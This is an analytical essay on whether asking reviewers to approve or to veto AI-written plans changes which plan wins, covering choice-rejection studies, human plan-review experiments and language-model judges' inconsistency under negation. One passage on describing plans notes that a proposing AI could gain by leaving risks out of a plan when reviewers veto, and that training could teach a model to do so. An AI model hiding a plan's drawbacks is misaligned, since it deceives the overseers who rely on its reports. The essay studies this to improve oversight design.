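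The bold plan is the enriched option, so the published results on choosing and rejecting suggest what might happen. For a given share of engineers who approve the bold plan, the table shows how many would end up with it under each explanation if they were asked to veto instead.

| Approve the bold plan | Keep it after a veto: compatibility | Keep it after a veto: accentuation | Keep it after a veto: noisy rejection |
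|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 43% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 24% | 50% | 50% |
| 29% | 11% | 39% | 39% |

The first two figures in the top row are the enriched parent's shares in Shafir and Cheek's first rewritten custody problem. The odds in the parent's favor were 3.2 times as high in the choose frame as in the reject frame, and the compatibility column applies that ratio to the other rows. The accentuation column shows the results if approving doubles the perceived difference between the plans. The last column shows the results if 24% of the engineers told to veto name the plan they want to keep.

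In the top row, the winner changes only under the compatibility account. The bold plan goes ahead if the company asks for approvals, and the modest plan goes ahead if it asks for vetoes. Under the other two accounts, the bold plan wins either way, but by a smaller margin when the company asks for vetoes.

The bottom row matters more to a manager who hopes a veto instruction will make reviewers cautious. The instruction will have that effect if compatibility is right, and the unpopular bold plan will get through less often. If either of the other accounts is right, the plan will get through more often, 39% of the time instead of 29%.

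The sizes in the compatibility column are probably too large for a typical pair of plans, because they come from a problem that Shafir and Cheek designed to bring out the effect. Across Shafir's original problems, Chandrashekar and colleagues found an average effect close to zero.

Adding reviewers would not remove the problem. If five engineers vote independently and the majority decides, a plan that each approves with a probability of 71% wins 85% of the time, while one that each keeps with a probability of 43% wins 37% of the time. The gap between the instructions grows from 28 points to 48. Under accentuation or noisy rejection, it would grow from 10 points to 15, but the bold plan would still usually win.

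### What studies of plan review have found

No published experiment seems to have asked one group to approve and another to veto the same AI plans. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) comes closest to stating the concern, though about a different task. It points out that developers who collect human ratings to train AI models usually ask which of two responses is better, not which is worse. If Shafir is right, this could lead raters to give too much weight to good features. The paper's experiments tested AI models, not raters.

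A small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) did test wording on people. Fifteen participants rated how harmful requests to an AI system were on a scale from 1 to 100, and two of the requests appeared in two versions with the same meaning. The ratings differed significantly between versions for one of the two requests (*p* = 0.025), but with two tests, a result at least that strong would turn up by chance about 5% of the time. A test of approving versus vetoing would also need to change the question while keeping the options the same, whereas this survey changed only the wording of the requests.

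The best evidence on how people choose between rival AI plans comes from *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025), in which 126 people answered 300 multi-step math and trivia questions. An AI model had written two plans for each question, and participants said which they thought would help them more. The researchers then assigned them one of the plans at random and recorded whether they got the right answer and how quickly. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

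People's preferences predicted which plan was more helpful less than 63% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. People tended to prefer plans that were short or repeated words from the question, but these features did not predict success. Balepur and colleagues looked at all 129 cases in which people had preferred the less helpful plan. They concluded that people had missed unexpected flaws, liked steps that were only superficially appealing, or disliked unfamiliar methods.

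Everyone in that study answered the equivalent of a choose question. If rejecting directs attention to drawbacks, asking which plan was worse might have helped people notice the flaws they missed, but nobody has tried it. The study also suggests that a change of winner may do little harm, since people did about equally well with the plans they had preferred and those they had not. The wrong plan would matter more in the database move, where it could lose orders and not just waste a minute of someone's time.

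### Reviewers who accept almost everything

Vetoing helps only if reviewers recognize a bad plan, and they often don't. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking a flight. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Its plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for three. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result, and about half of them could edit the plans first.

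Between 75% and 97% of participants judged the correct plans rightly, depending on the task and group, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones rightly. Among participants who could not edit the plans, trust averaged 87% for both correct and flawed plans. Overall, participants were right half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

Some of that trust was more reasonable than it looks. The credit card plan was classed as flawed, but the assistant succeeded with it 78% of the time without help. The plan for a trip to Japan was classed as correct, but the assistant succeeded with it only 6% of the time because it kept picking itineraries that did not match the request. All three flawed plans were also for tasks that pilot participants had considered risky, so the study cannot separate reactions to risk from reactions to flaws.

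Being able to edit the plans did not make people better judges of them. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the quality of the worst plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but lowered the three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Professionals can be just as lenient. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with coding agents, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes later or expected to check the result. One said they had learned from repeated confirmation requests to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Felder and colleagues also cite a coding tool whose users approved 82% of its plans in everyday work. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because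 most of the plans may have been good.

Habitual clicking could change which plan wins, much as the fixed order of the parents could have distorted the custody result in Many Labs 2. Suppose that 20% of reviewers always click the top plan, and that 60% of the rest prefer the bold plan under both instructions. If the bold plan is at the top, 68% of reviewers approve it (0.8 × 60 + 20), but only 48% keep it when asked to veto (0.8 × 60), because the habitual clickers then reject it. Showing the plans in random order would remove this effect on average.

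People catch flaws more easily when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that passed the available checks, or had a defect that made a check fail. Participants readily noticed failed checks, but they often missed the defects that passed while feeling confident in their judgment. The study tested finished code, and a plan usually has even fewer warning signs because nothing has run yet. If reviewers miss the bold plan's risk, giving drawbacks more weight will not count against that plan.

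### From short descriptions to real plans

Plans are much longer than the descriptions in the custody problem. The 16 plans that users accepted in Waypoint contained 210 criteria for checking the work, or about 13 per plan, in addition to the steps. One interviewee would read no more than a page of a plan before accepting one.

A plan's length could make the asymmetry larger or smaller. People who can't read the whole plan have to choose what to read, and the question they are asked may influence that choice. An engineer asked to veto plans might go straight to the section on risks, while one asked to approve a plan might read about the benefits. The effect would then be larger than with short descriptions, where everyone sees every feature. But people may also save effort by reading only the summary, in which case both groups would see the same few points.

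A plan's most serious drawback may not appear in the plan. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented only deep in another team's internal pages. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Unlike a custody juror, who can see that frequent travel is a drawback without outside knowledge, a reviewer may need years of experience with a system to see what is wrong with a plan for changing it.

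Expertise might therefore make the bold plan look more enriched, since experts can see risks that novices would miss. But it might make the wording matter less. Shortlists made by inclusion and exclusion differ less among people who know the subject well, and experts may already have a firm view of how much risk is acceptable. The experiments on choosing and rejecting have mostly used students and online workers, so there is little basis for saying which effect would be stronger.

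Those experiments also rarely had real consequences, which seem to affect how carefully people review. The interviewees in Felder and colleagues' study put more effort into plans for large features and sensitive components, and often skipped planning for small changes. More care should reduce misreadings of the instruction, which would shrink the gap between approving and vetoing if noisy rejection causes it. If compatibility causes the gap, more care might not help, because a careful reviewer can still look for the wrong kind of evidence.

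The largest difference from the laboratory may be that the system proposing a plan also lists the plan's advantages and drawbacks. The proposer can therefore decide how enriched the option is, as Shafir could in his experiments. The compatibility account's formula, which weights drawbacks at 0.5 when choosing and 2 when rejecting, gives an idea of what the proposer could gain from this.

| Change to the description | Gain in score when reviewers approve | Gain in score when reviewers veto |
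|---|---|---|
| Add an advantage worth +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave out a drawback worth −4 | 2 | 8 |

Exaggerating a plan's benefits is more effective than hiding a risk of the same size when reviewers approve one plan, but less effective when they veto the rest. A company that switched to vetoes to get reviewers to think about risks would therefore increase the reward for leaving risks out. Developers often train AI models on people's preferences, and a model trained on which plans survive a veto could learn to write plans that mention few problems, even if no one deliberately programmed it to.

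*Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) considers a similar problem in hiring, where applicants describe themselves in flattering terms. It suggests that AI tools could extract the facts and present them all in positive terms or all in negative terms. For plans, this would stop one system from writing "succeeds 95% of the time" while its rival writes "fails 5% of the time", but it would not reveal a risk that the proposer left out. A separate person or system could address that more directly by listing the drawbacks, which would also fit Drexler's proposal for independent evaluation.

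### Possible remedies

The most obvious safeguard is to ask each reviewer both questions and flag any plan that they both approve and veto. When Shafir asked both questions about lotteries, 22% of people named the same lottery in both answers, so a company might have to review about a fifth of its decisions again. Many of the flags would be simple mistakes that reviewers could correct immediately. But people who see both questions together tend to make their answers match, as Downs and Shafir found with opposite adjectives, so the company could miss the cases in which the wording had decided the result.

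Giving the two questions to different reviewers avoids this, but then most flags come from differences in the reviewers' preferences rather than from the wording. At the custody problem's rates of 71% and 43%, one reviewer who approves and another who vetoes would end up with different plans 53% of the time, but two reviewers who both approve would already disagree 41% of the time. The company would also need a third person to settle disagreements, and would have to decide which question to ask that person.

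If wrong answers are the main problem, a simpler remedy is to show the consequence before the decision takes effect: "You have vetoed the modest plan. The bold plan will go ahead." This would alert people who had mistakenly named the plan they wanted. It would do little for someone who understood the instruction but was looking mainly for faults, and people who press Enter out of habit may not read it.

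Randomizing the instruction would keep a manager's choice of wording from favoring bold or modest plans. If the custody figures applied, the bold plan would go ahead 57% of the time, halfway between 71% and 43%. But each decision would still depend on the wording, and two identical cases could end differently because of a coin toss. Randomization is more useful for measurement, since the company could eventually use its own records to estimate how large the difference was.

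Fixed criteria are more promising in principle. If a company decides before seeing any plans that it will accept at most a 1% chance of losing a day's orders, both groups of engineers have to check the plans against the same limit. The company has then set the formula's weight on drawbacks in advance, so the weight doesn't depend on how the question is asked. The company could still choose bad criteria.

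The evidence on such aids is mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The added confidence could make reviewers less willing to reconsider.

In a controlled study, Felder and colleagues asked 16 developers to review one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Waypoint displays a plan's assumptions, decisions and criteria separately, and users can comment on each. Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. With Waypoint, the developers asked for tests or other evidence more often (20 times versus 6) and made more corrections to what the software should do (15 versus 7). They were also more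 willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

These results suggest that the display made people review more actively, but they don't show that it helped them catch bad plans. When the researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans, every version passed the functional tests, as did 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan.

Another approach is to make people think about a plan before judging it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a crucial step failed or changed, a third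 did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered "what if" questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that did neither exercise. So "what if" questions may not expose risks, even though they sound as if they should.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict this. In it, looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of an accurate verdict compared with doing neither exercise. But the adjustment also exactly reversed the ranking of the four groups, and it reversed the difference between tasks with and without errors. The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded accurate answers as inaccurate. If so, the adjusted analysis supports looking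 for assumptions more strongly than the unadjusted comparison does.

When Magentic-UI asked users to approve or disapprove an action, four of the 12 people in a study wanted a third option that would let them change the plan. For the online store, a reviewer who likes the bold plan's benefits but not its risk might ask to try it first on a copy of the database, instead of giving an answer that depends on how the instruction is worded.

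### An experiment on approving and vetoing

A direct test could start with two plans, because people who have to veto five plans out of six may just look for the best one. Software engineers would read both plans in random order. One group would be asked to approve a plan and the other to veto one, with no other difference between the groups.

To detect a difference between 60% and 50% of reviewers ending up with the bold plan, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

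*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.1² ≈ 390 reviewers.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a gap between 71% and 43% would take about 48 reviewers in each group, while detecting a gap between 55% and 50% would take about 1,565. Existing studies of how professionals review plans are far too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

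The pairs of plans could follow the general design outlined earlier. Other engineers would first rate how attractive each plan is, and the bold plan would have the higher rating in some pairs, an equal rating in others and the lower rating in the rest. A pair with one sound plan and one that obviously cannot work would replace the certain win and the certain loss.

The same design could test whether the results carry over from short descriptions to real plans. Half of each group would read a five-line summary and the other half the full document. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap due to length would take about 780 engineers in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in total. A smaller experiment could vary which system writes the list of drawbacks, the proposing one or an independent one, but only if the effect is likely to be large.

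Researchers could also give reviewers a real stake by having agents carry out the plans and paying reviewers according to the results. In Felder and colleagues' study, carrying out a plan cost an average of $3.29 with the ordinary tools and $4.15 with Waypoint. Running each plan 100 times in an isolated copy of the system, which is enough to estimate how often a bold plan fails, would therefore cost about $330 to $415. The tasks would have to be hard enough for the choice of plan to affect the results. The experiment could then measure whether approving and vetoing lead to different plans and which leads to better results.

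## Whether AI models show the same asymmetry

Developers often have one language model judge what another has written. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) calls this a central way of evaluating generated text, and it can also determine which plans reach a human reviewer. If six systems propose ways to speed up the online store, a judging model can pick the best plan or discard the worst ones. If it removes the bold plan, the engineers can't approve that plan, however their own instruction is worded. A model may screen thousands of sets of plans with the same prompt, so any effect of the prompt's wording would recur in all of them.

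Nobody seems to have tested a current model on a range of enriched and plain options. The evidence comes from research on whether models give consistent answers to opposite questions, and from two studies that gave older models the custody problem.

### Negation invariance

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term negation invariance for the requirement that if a model picks A as the better of two items, it should pick B as the worse. This is procedure invariance applied to a model's judgments.

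To score a model, they ask both questions about pairs of items and count how often the answers are opposite, as they should be. For pairs of enriched and plain options, let *p* and *q* again be the percentages in which the model names the enriched option twice and the plain option twice. Then

negation score = 100 − (*p* + *q*)

sum of shares for the enriched option = 100 + (*p* − *q*).

A perfect score therefore requires a sum of 100. A score of 80 allows any sum from 80 to 120, because every contradiction lowers the score, but whether it raises or lowers the sum depends on which option it favors. Researchers can measure *p* and *q* directly by asking a model each question in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second.

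Liu and colleagues tested ten models, all now several generations old, on three tasks: judging which summary was more coherent, which document was more relevant and which event happened later. The table shows five of the models. The order score is the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the same item in both orders.

| Model | Order score, summaries | Negation score, summaries | Negation score, documents | Negation score, events |
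|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 59.3 | 84.0 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 63.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 88.2 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

Random guessing would score about 50. Even DeepSeek-V2, which had the highest negation score on every task, gave contradictory answers in 9% to 15% of pairs. Asking models to reason before answering did not generally help. Llama 2 13B's negation score for summaries fell from 84.0 to 40.3 when it was asked to reason first.

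These contradictions are not evidence for compatibility. An event has no advantages or drawbacks that could make it "later", so weighing them differently cannot explain the errors on that task. Coherence and relevance are also single qualities, and the researchers did not build the pairs to contrast a mixed option with a bland one.

A training experiment suggests that order and negation are separate problems. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary comparisons of summaries, its order score rose from 70.2 to 91.2, but its negation score fell from 63.8 to 60.8. Adding comparisons that asked the opposite question raised the negation score to 87.9 and barely changed how often the model agreed with people.

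### Trouble with negated questions

An earlier paper, *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023), tested seven models on science and common-sense questions with two possible answers. After ten worked examples, each model was asked either to pick the right answer or to eliminate the wrong one. Elimination was less accurate for every model and every set of questions. Small models often did worse than guessing, but the gap narrowed as models got larger.

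Randomness explains little of the disagreement between the two methods. When GPT-3.5 answered without first writing out its reasoning, choosing directly and eliminating options gave the same answer on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the set. Repeating the direct method gave the same answer on 97% to 98%. In a sample of failed eliminations, many of the explanations gave reasons why an option was right when the task was to find the wrong one. This resembles a person choosing an option when asked to reject one. Errors also accumulated on questions with more options, where the Llama 2 models became less accurate with each additional elimination.

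Newer models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models with pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. The negation called for a different answer, but on questions the models had first answered correctly, they changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) offers an explanation. Given the words "An animal that cannot fly is a", a model may continue with "bird". The negation does make "bird" less likely, but a shortcut learned early in training can outweigh that effect. When the researchers disabled some of the components responsible for the shortcut, the models largely recovered the right preference. A model asked to judge which plan is worst could similarly process the word "worst" and still name the best plan.

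The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or with "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% under a compound one. A model may therefore give different answers when asked which plan to reject, which is worse, and which not to choose.

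### Order of presentation

A model that always names the second option would give that option a sum of 200, whatever it contained. Real models have weaker position biases. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models that screened résumés picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the effect on the sum of shares, but the contradictions still count in the negation score.

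The order of information within a description can also matter. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases and asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 1 to 10. Some versions put the incriminating evidence first and others the exonerating evidence. The order changed both models' ratings, though GPT-5.2's changed less. Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably remove the effect. A model's judgment of a plan might likewise depend on whether the risks come before or after the benefits, so a test should vary that order as well as the order of the plans.

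### The custody problem

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the custody problem and other experiments from Many Labs 2. The table compares the model with people.

| Respondents | Answers | Award to Parent B | Deny to Parent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1993 | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119 |
| People, Many Labs 2 | 7,901 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93 |
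| GPT-3.5 | 857 | 95.8% | 100% | 195.8 |

Park and colleagues count this as a successful replication of Shafir's result, but a sum of almost 200 is far above any found in people. If the model had ignored the word "deny", it would have named Parent B 95.8% of the time under both questions, and the resulting sum of 191.6 would explain nearly all of what they found.

A habit of naming the parent listed in a certain position could also explain the result. On a question about politics, GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers, it described itself as strongly liberal in 99.3% of runs, so it almost always picked the last answer. The researchers also reversed the order in six other experiments, but not in the custody problem.

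Two years later, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result in other models. For *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, they collected 1,000 answers per setup from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They repeated this at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In five of the 15 combinations of model and temperature, the answers varied too little to calculate an effect. In the other ten, the effect ran in the opposite direction to Shafir's.

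The size of these effects is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's only calculable effect was −15.73, but its *p*-value was 0.79. With 1,000 answers, an effect that large should be overwhelmingly significant, so the figure is probably so large because the model's answers were nearly identical. Saynova and colleagues warn that low variation inflates effect sizes. Llama 3 8B's figures are more usable, ranging from −0.42 to −1.04, compared with −0.13 for people in Many Labs 2.

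The simple compatibility formula rules out a negative effect, but the custody problem is a poor test of it if the models, like people today, treated Parent A's features as good. A preference for options listed in one position could also produce a negative effect, and raising the temperature would not remove that preference. Sampling one model a thousand times also differs from asking a thousand jurors. It gives a precise estimate of how that model responds to one prompt, but little evidence about other prompts or pairs of options.

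More recent work has not filled the gap. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 classic human experiments on ten newer models. They scored only findings that later human research had supported, and the 12 experiments did not include Shafir's from 1993.

### Whether the models have memorized the problem

The custody problem was published in 1993 and the Many Labs 2 results in 2018, so the models' training data may include both. GPT-3.5's answers went in the direction of the 1993 result, and the later models' answers went in the direction of the Many Labs 2 result. If the models had been reproducing the published percentages, their sums should have been close to 119 or 93. GPT-3.5's sum of 195.8 is not close to either, but it could still have learned the general claim that Parent B tends to be both chosen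 and rejected.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested AI models for classic psychological effects in 41,904 trials and found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A model may therefore show the asymmetry with Shafir's own wording but not with a new pair of plans, or the reverse.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) compared a model called Jev's answers to a famous problem, which describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses, with its answers to an edited version. In the original, Jev picked the risky option in 15 of 250 answers when the outcomes were described as losses and the risky option came first, but almost never otherwise. In the edited version, it picked the certain option in all 1,000 answers.

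The effect on Jev was much larger than its picks showed. In the original version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev assigned to the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points, usually without changing its pick. A test of choosing and rejecting should therefore record probabilities where possible, since a model can weigh the options differently and still pick the same one.

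### Isolating a change in weights

Two kinds of pairs from the experiment proposed for people would also suit models. One kind has an enriched option and a plain one, and the other has two plain options, one better than the other. Researchers would show every pair in both orders. The table shows the sums that each cause would produce if it acted alone, assuming that the model prefers the enriched option, or the better plain one, when choosing.

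| Cause | Sum for the enriched option | Sum for the better of two plain options |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the option in one position | 100 | 100 |
| Always overlooks "worst" and names the best | 200 | 200 |
| Gives drawbacks more weight when rejecting | 100 to 200 | About 100 |

Only a change in weights raises the first sum without raising the second. The plain pairs should be about as hard to judge as the enriched ones, because models are less consistent when two items are close in quality. Varying the wording of the reject question would also test this, since a change in weights should not depend on whether the prompt contains "reject", "worse" or "not".

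The researchers could not assume that the remaining contradictions were random. If a model that makes random errors around a single ranking prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, and they were too large for such errors to explain. Some of a model's contradictions could therefore favor enriched options for reasons unrelated to the question.

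Tests of other framing effects can't replace this experiment. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that describing outcomes as losses instead of gains made six models pick the safe option less often, by 27 to 79 percentage points when they had no additional information. That result is a failure of description invariance, but this experiment tests procedure invariance, which is whether the same option wins when models are asked to choose as when they are asked to reject.

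*OMIT the Action* (2026) uses dilemmas that are closer to approving or vetoing a single plan. In one, the model must decide whether to start repaying a debt. In the mirror version, a bank transfer is already scheduled, and the model must decide whether to cancel it. If the answers differ, the cause could be a preference for leaving things as they are rather than a change in how the model weighs the pros and cons of repayment.

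The direct experiment would be fairly small, because the same model can answer both questions about every pair. Suppose it named the enriched plan twice in 15% of pairs and the plain plan twice in 5%, for a sum of 110. If the pairs were independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 0.10² ≈ 149 pairs.

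The test would need 149 different pairs of plans, since running one pair 149 times would show only how the model responds to that pair. Writing new plans would also prevent the model from recognizing a published problem.
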